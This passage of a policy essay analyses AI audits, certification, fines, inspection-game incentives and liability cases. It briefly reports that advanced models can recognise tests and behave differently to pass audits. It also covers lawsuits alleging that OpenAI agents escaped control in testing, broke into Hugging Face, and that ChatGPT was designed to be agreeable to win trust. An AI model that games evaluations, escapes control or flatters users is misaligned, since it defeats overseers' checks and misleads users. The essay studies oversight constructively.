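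The proposal also depends on the government finding out what auditors missed. Bova et al. assume that it always does. If it discovers only half the failures, the payment must exceed 2 units instead of 1 to make good auditing worthwhile, and if it discovers a tenth, the payment must exceed 10. Incident reports could help, because a serious accident at a company that passed its audit gives the government a reason to examine the auditor.

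Nobody yet knows how often real auditors would catch an unsafe AI developer. In *Both Eyes Open*, an earlier version of the paper, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) suggest estimating this from audits of related technologies, though they acknowledge that the answer might come too late to correct a bad scheme. The later version also finds that incentives for auditors help less with ten AI companies than with 50. Only a handful of companies build the leading models.

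Good auditing can even do harm in this model when the risks are low, because it slows companies down. Bova et al. suppose, for example, that language models carry a disaster risk of about 50% and that skipping safety work makes companies four times as fast. Audits would then mostly delay useful products. But this result counts only the companies' own gains and losses. Audits look much better when the calculation includes harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of getting the technology early.

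Bounties still suit some purposes. Many software companies pay outsiders who report security flaws, and Bova et al. cite evidence that this works well. Those companies volunteer and aren't punished for the flaws reported, so they have no reason to hide problems. Governments could undermine such a scheme by basing penalties on its results. A public ranking of auditors by how many violations they found could fail in the same way as a bounty.

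### Certification as a selling point

Certification could give developers a commercial reason to welcome an audit. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and so won't pay extra for quality.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that voluntary disclosure won't solve this. A company that publishes its product's weaknesses gives material to competitors, regulators and people who might sue it, and it can avoid this by staying silent. Customers also have little reason to believe unverified disclosures. Laws that require every large developer to publish the same information reduce the advantage of silence, but they don't by themselves ensure that anyone verifies the information.

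Investors face the same difficulty. In a survey of 56 venture-capital professionals that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to be more successful, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good.

They then compared ten existing schemes, including the EU's rules for high-risk systems, international standards and companies' own toolkits. Six gave buyers no usable signal of quality and three gave a partial one. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss certificate, gave a strong one. None of the ten required evidence that a system benefits the people it affects.

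They propose a certificate with several levels, issued by a body with no ties to the AI industry. To reach the basic level, a developer would show that it manages risks properly, using evidence that many companies already collect. Higher levels would require evidence of good results in actual use. The certifier would assess the whole product, including how people use it and what happens after release, instead of only testing the model in advance.

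The idea borrows from green-building ratings, which have several levels, and from SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customers' data. No law made SOC 2 compulsory, but large customers began to demand it from suppliers, and companies that wanted their business had to comply. AI developers could come under the same pressure, since a few big customers account for much of their revenue.

SOC 2 protects the buyer's own data, though, so buyers have a reason to ask for it. They have much less reason to ask for a certificate that their AI supplier won't harm strangers. The market signal is therefore likely to work best for faults that hurt paying customers. Certificates based on real-world results would also be expensive, because an AI tool that helps patients in one hospital may fail in another with different staff and procedures. Papakonstantinou and colleagues make a reasonable case that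 such a certificate is missing, but don't offer evidence that it would make AI products safer.

### Audits that companies or models can game

A company can prepare for any fixed test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that advanced AI models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested and to change how they behave. A model could pass an audit in this way even if its developer acted in good faith.

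An audit also covers a product at only one moment. Developers can release several models in a year, and users find uses that no tester thought of. A developer that behaves well until its yearly audit ends is like the exploiter in the earlier games, who waits until its partner stops checking closely.

Auditors can make gaming harder by keeping some of their tests secret, as Apollo Research did with Anthropic's command classifier. The repeat measurements in Gujarat had a similar purpose, because they could expose an auditor who invented a reading. Auditors can also compare a model's test results with records from ordinary use, where the model is less likely to treat its input as a test. The comparison requires access to private data, and the developer could still choose which records to hand over unless the law gives auditors the right to select them.

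None of these methods removes the problem, particularly if a model can recognise even a well-disguised test. But they make cheating harder, and an imperfect audit can still deter a developer if enough customers refuse products that fail.

### When certificates make users careless

People who see a certificate may stop checking for themselves. This saves effort at little risk if the certificate is accurate and covers the errors they care about. But users who think a certificate guarantees more than it does may skip checks that are worth making. For example, a user might take a safety certificate to mean that only 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrong when the true figure is 5%.

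Customers are likely to misread a certificate that concerns something remote from daily use. A developer that passes its Illinois audit will have shown that it follows its plan for preventing catastrophes, but they may hear only that independent auditors approved the company.

Weak certificates can also attract untrustworthy companies. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) studied websites that carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. The seal was easy to get, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. A competing scheme with somewhat stricter requirements seemed to do better.

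An AI certificate would therefore work better with strict entry requirements and a plain statement of what the auditor tested. The auditor could state on the label that it found errors in 4% of a chatbot's answers to tax questions, and that nobody tested its medical advice. Users could then tell which answers to check. The certifier would have to repeat the test after each major update, and withdraw the label if the developer refused, because users who have stopped checking won't notice when the label goes out of date.

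## Fines, lawsuits and liability

When an audit exposes a fault, the developer has reason to fix it only if it would otherwise lose more than the safety work costs. A fine is large enough if its amount, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is more than the developer saves by skipping the work. If a developer saves $2 million by skipping a round of tests and has a 1 in 4 chance of being caught, the fine must be more than $8 million.

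### What the maximum fines could deter

From January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act takes effect, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026). These penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. An amendment cut both limits by 90%, from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

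The EU ties its fines to the size of the company. European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines on providers of general-purpose AI models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The table shows the largest saving that each maximum fine could deter.

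| Maximum fine | If the developer is certain to be caught | With a 1 in 4 chance | With a 1 in 20 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation: $1 million | $1 million | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| New York, later violation: $3 million | $3 million | $750,000 | $150,000 |
| EU, turnover of €500 million: €15 million | €15 million | €3.75 million | €750,000 |
| EU, Alphabet: €9 billion | €9 billion | €2.25 billion | €450 million |

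A fine set as a percentage of revenue is a better deterrent because the gain from cutting corners tends to grow with the company. If delaying a release for more testing would cost 1% of a year's revenue, the delay would cost $5 million for the smallest company New York's law covers and $100 million for one 20 times as large. New York's maximum first fine is too small to deter either company, even if it is certain to be caught. A fine of 3% of revenue would deter both if the chance of being caught is above one in three.

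Actual fines may be far below these limits. The European Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate. However, one decision to skimp on safety could break New York's law in several ways, for example if a developer ignores its own safety framework and then fails to report the resulting incident. Bad publicity could also cost a company more than the fine. But only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, and people harmed by an AI system can't sue under it.

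### When a fine depends on somebody checking

A developer's chance of being caught building unsafely depends on how often users check, and users check less when they expect to find nothing wrong. The inspection game models this. A developer decides whether to build safely, and a user decides whether to check. The developer pays a fine only if it builds unsafely and the user checks.

In the units used earlier, building unsafely saves the developer 0.5. Checking lowers the user's payoff by 0.1 but avoids a loss of 0.8 if the product is unsafe. If the user always checked, the developer would build safely and the checks would find nothing. If the user never checked, the developer would have no reason to build safely. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to choose unpredictably, as a goalkeeper and a penalty taker do.

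At equilibrium, the developer can't gain by changing how often it releases unsafe products, and the user can't gain by changing how often they check. This requires the checking rate times the fine to equal the developer's saving of 0.5, and the share of unsafe products times 0.8 to equal the user's checking cost.

| Fine | Checking cost | How often users check | Share of unsafe products |
|---|---|---|---|
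| 2 | 0.1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 25% | 6.25% |

Doubling the fine halves the amount of checking but doesn't change the share of unsafe products. Halving the cost of checking cuts that share in half.

When the fine rises from 2 to 4, users are still checking 25% of the time, so an unsafe developer expects to pay 1 unit in fines to save 0.5. Developers become safer, so users find fewer faults and gradually stop checking. Once users check less than 12.5% of the time, cutting corners is profitable again, so the larger fine improves safety only temporarily.

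In the long run, the larger fine doesn't help users. They save effort by checking less but suffer more faults that checking would have caught, and these effects cancel out exactly. Bystanders may end up worse off if users' checks also protect them, because the share of rounds in which an unsafe product goes unchecked rises from 9.4% to 10.9%.

In *Trust or Check?*, a large enough fine makes developers build safe systems however careless users are, but only because Bashir and colleagues assume that developers are automatically fined for every violation.

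*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) calls it paradoxical that the size of the punishment doesn't affect the violation rate, and argues that the paradox disappears in finite populations. The lack of effect also depends on people checking more often when violations are more common, which real people may do slowly or not at all.

### What people did in the laboratory

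Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction with 196 people in Leipzig (*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, 2009). Participants first earned money in a quiz. Then, in each of 30 rounds, a computer put them into groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to check one potential thief, and received 10 for catching a theft.

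The fine was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. One experiment started with the low fine and the other with the high one. In theory, the theft rate should have been 50% under both fines, while the inspection rate should have been 83% under the low fine and 20% under the high one. The table gives the middle half of the rates that Rauhut and Junker observed across rounds.

| | Theft, low fine | Theft, high fine | Inspection, low fine | Inspection, high fine |
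|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 50% | 50% | 83% | 20% |
| Low fine first | 54–66% | 33–46% | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| High fine first | 64–72% | 44–52% | 54–64% | 42–56% |

Inspectors looked less often when the fine was high, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. Theft fell by about 20 percentage points, although the theory predicts no change. Quadrupling the fine prevented only about three thefts in ten.

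This is partly because the inspectors were slow to adjust. In the experiment that began with the low fine, people stole about 40% of the time after the fine was raised. An inspection then earned an average of 4 points and cost 5, so inspectors would have done better to stop. About a third of them kept inspecting, which held the expected fine at around 9 points, well above the 5 gained from a theft. Rauhut and Junker could reproduce the results in simulations only by making about half of each decision random, and they conclude that punishment deters people because people are not fully rational.

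Chatbot users are probably less vigilant than these inspectors, who had no other task and learned after every round whether the other person had stolen, even if they hadn't looked. A user who skips a check may never find out whether the answer was wrong. An AI company is also better able than a student to work out the odds of being caught. Both differences suggest that if detection were left to users, fines would deter developers less than they deterred the thieves in Leipzig.

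Rewards may be an alternative to fines. In related experiments, employers could reward or punish workers with or without inspecting them, and rewards did more to encourage good work. A government could similarly reward AI suppliers that have good safety records with longer contracts.

### Who should look for violations

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) describes the game's general rule that each side's incentives affect only what the other side does. A policy that aims to reduce violations should therefore change the checker's incentives, by making checks easier or more rewarding. Bounties are a risky way to do this, because checkers stop earning them once developers comply.

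It is better for an inspector to keep looking even when there is little to find. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that if an inspector can commit in advance to a random pattern of inspections, the other side obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. In the example above, a regulator that always inspects slightly more than 25% of the time makes cutting corners unprofitable at a fine of 2. At a fine of 20, slightly more than 2.5% is enough. Commitment therefore makes large fines useful again, because the inspector doesn't relax when the fines work.

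Users can't commit to checking AI systems regularly, since each of them gains by skipping a check. A public agency can if a law sets the number of inspections and pays for them. But if the agency finds nothing for several years, a complacent government may cut its budget. The agency should avoid revealing when it has used up its inspections for the year, because a developer that knows none are left has no reason to behave.

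Insurers have their own reason to check AI systems, because they pay for accidents. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models professional firms, such as a group of radiologists, that use AI and promise to compensate clients for mistakes. A careful firm can afford to promise more than a careless one because it expects to pay out less often, so the size of the promise helps clients tell the two apart. Insurance weakens this signal if the insurer charges both kinds of firm the same premium.

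In Bauer's model, insurance makes a firm's promise more informative only if the insurer audits the firm. The range of jobs over which a promise can separate careful firms from careless ones is proportional to W + (1 + λ)qK, where W is the firm's own capital, K is the most the insurer will pay, q is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals how careful the firm is, and λ is the insurer's markup. For a firm with $1 million of its own and $10 million of insurance, the total is $1 million if the insurer never audits, and $6 million if its audits succeed half the time and it charges no markup.

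The same reasoning could apply to AI developers, although Bauer doesn't model them. Catalini and colleagues likewise expect companies to sell guarantees of AI agents' work, and want liability rules that make firms bear the risk of rare disasters. But a guarantee covers only as much as the company and its insurer can pay. Bauer reports that some general policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026, and that the AI liability policies that appeared in 2025 and 2026 have limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Those limits are less than a tenth of the $1 billion in damage that the state laws on advanced AI use to define a catastrophe. If a developer could pay for only a fifth of the harm from a disaster, its financial incentive to prevent it would be a fifth of what it would be if the developer could pay for all the harm.

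### When the user relied on a wrong answer

Liability gives people harmed by an AI system a reason to find the fault themselves, since they receive any damages. It also raises the question of what users can recover if they failed to check the system.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal sided with a customer who hadn't checked a chatbot's answer. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that he could have read that page. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

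In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial in a defamation suit over a false answer from ChatGPT. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, and it falsely said the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon established that the claim was false and never published it. Walters sued. The court held that a reasonable reader who had seen those warnings would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters hadn't shown OpenAI to be at fault, and that he had suffered no loss.

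These rulings are compatible. Moffatt sued the company that had put the chatbot on its website, over advice that cost him money. The statement Walters sued the developer over harmed nobody, largely because the journalist had checked it. Neither ruling binds courts elsewhere, but they suggest that a user's failure to check matters more when a general-purpose chatbot comes with clear warnings than when a business presents an answer as its own.

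A disclaimer can therefore shift a loss to the user without making the user more careful. General warnings had little effect in the experiments on chatbot users, yet they helped OpenAI in court. If courts gave these warnings much weight, developers could reduce their liability at almost no cost while users still didn't check the output. Developers would then have less incentive to build safe systems than if there were no disclaimers.

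A sensible test would be whether the check was worth making. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. A self-interested user would apply the same rule when deciding whether to check, but would count only their own losses, while Hand's rule counts everybody's. A lawyer who can look up a citation in three minutes should do so, because a false one can lose a client's case. An airline passenger has much less reason to doubt the airline's own website.

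### Europe's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes it too difficult to prove. Companies can't use their terms of service to exclude this liability.

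Users still have a reason to be careful, because a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. The directive doesn't specify how carefully someone should check a chatbot, so courts will have to decide case by case.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. A patient injured by a wrong dose could claim, as could someone whose AI agent deleted their family photographs. A passenger in Moffatt's position could not, nor could a company whose agent deleted its code. The directive does not cover much of the unchecked work described earlier, including invented citations.

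A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of those cases. It covered claims that a company had been at fault. If the claimant showed a relevant fault, courts could have presumed that it led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's rules on proof still apply to such claims.

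### Proposals in the US Congress

American proposals differ on who should pay when a user fails to check an AI system. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. It would also void user agreements that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. A business that only used the system could ask to be dropped from the case if the developer was available and able to pay.

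Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 would also make such waivers unenforceable. Under the draft, if a developer and a business both contributed to the harm, each could be liable for all of it (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, 2026). In October, a House Democrat released another draft meant to make it easier to sue developers (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026).

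Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed nearly the opposite in 2025. Her bill would keep doctors, lawyers and other professionals liable for errors in their work but protect developers that publish how their systems work, unless those developers acted recklessly, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*.

Her approach gives professionals a strong reason to check, and they are often well placed to do so. But it doesn't account for errors that a developer could prevent for less than it costs professionals to catch them. Suppose a legal chatbot produces 100,000 false citations a year, each costing a lawyer $50 of work to catch and replace, and the developer could prevent half of them for $1 million. Prevention would save lawyers $2.5 million, but a developer with no liability would pay for it only if enough lawyers would otherwise stop using the chatbot.

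Customers do little to protect third parties from harm by AI models. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to a December 2026 report by the news site Transformer. The bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### The cases against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*).

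Several of the allegations concern why people don't check. The eight states claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). The Florida Attorney General alleges that the company played down dangerous errors. If courts accept such claims, companies could have to pay for encouraging too much trust as well as for the errors themselves. OpenAI says it has added protections for young users and will keep improving them. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) stresses that the states still have to prove their case.

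California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, concerns harm to outsiders. It follows the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the state considers "entirely foreseeable", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI doesn't dispute that its models broke into Hugging Face. A court has to decide whether the company's conduct was unlawful, and none had ruled on that when the state filed its case.

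The size of any penalty will depend mostly on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, too little to matter to OpenAI. They would owe $5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers.

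The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The amount would rise with the company's gains, but this penalty wouldn't deter misconduct by itself if developers sometimes escape detection. If a developer had a 1 in 4 chance of being caught and only had to return its gains when caught, it would keep three quarters of them on average.

OpenAI gave the attorney general's office the figure of 80 incidents, which nobody outside the company could easily have counted. Using such reports in a lawsuit may discourage other developers from looking for problems or writing them down. Penalties can reduce this risk if they are much larger for concealing a fault than for one the developer reports promptly. If a hidden fault has a 1 in 5 chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it must be more than five times the penalty for a reported fault for concealment to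 cost more on average. The EU's rules partly address this by allowing the full 3% fine when a provider withholds information or refuses access to a model.

Other authorities are still gathering evidence. A coalition of 15 states has demanded information about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported. A subpoena requires a company to hand over evidence, but it doesn't mean the company has broken the law.

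### Whether liability would hold back useful products

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another of Senator Josh Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Liability is meant to cause some delay, since a product that does more harm than good shouldn't go on sale. The objection has more force when a product's benefits are worth much more than its developer is paid.

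A free medical chatbot might benefit its users by $100 million a year, earn its developer $20 million and cause $30 million of harm. The benefit to users exceeds the harm by $70 million, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 million a year and might withdraw the chatbot. The developer could charge users, who gain more than enough to cover the loss, but some would stop using the chatbot, and those who can least afford to pay might benefit most from it. The risk of withdrawal is greatest for products that people give away, so the European directive exempts free, open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

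Liability could also lead to better products if the developer could prevent $15 million of the harm by spending $5 million, which it might otherwise have no financial reason to do. Whether liability does more good than harm therefore depends on how cheaply developers can prevent errors and how accurately courts assign blame, since making developers pay for harm they didn't cause discourages useful products without making them safer.

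The AI LEAD Act would allow lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law. Applying new rules to old conduct might compensate victims, but it can't change how safe a product was when people used it.

### Whether compensation would make users careless

Compensation reduces what a user loses by skipping a check. In the earlier example, an error wastes 30 minutes and the expected loss from an unchecked answer is 18 seconds, so a ten-second check is worth making. If compensation covers more than 44% of the loss, the user's expected loss falls below ten seconds and the check is no longer worth making.

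Reducing the payment when a user skips a reasonable check would restore the user's incentive to check. But the developer would then have less reason to prevent errors that users are supposed to catch, and it doesn't pay for the time users spend checking. Ten-second checks on a million answers take about 2,800 hours. If the developer could halve the error rate for less than the cost of those hours, users might no longer need to check, since the expected loss per answer would fall to nine seconds, less than the time a check takes. A rule based only on what the user should have done would not account for this possibility.

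Few users will receive full compensation. People rarely sue over 30 wasted minutes, and Moffatt had to bring a case to recover a few hundred dollars. Money also can't fully make up for a serious injury, so a patient with a right to compensation still has good reason to question a dose. Compensation is more likely to discourage checking in businesses whose contracts promise automatic refunds for an AI agent's mistakes, because they may come to treat checking as the supplier's job.

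Users may be careless even when they bear the loss. Lawyers already risk fines and their reputations when they file invented citations, and some still don't look them up. The case for reducing compensation is stronger for professionals who can check quickly and know what to look for than for people who couldn't have recognised the error. Making people in the second group bear the loss would prevent few mistakes and would remove one of the developer's reasons to prevent them.
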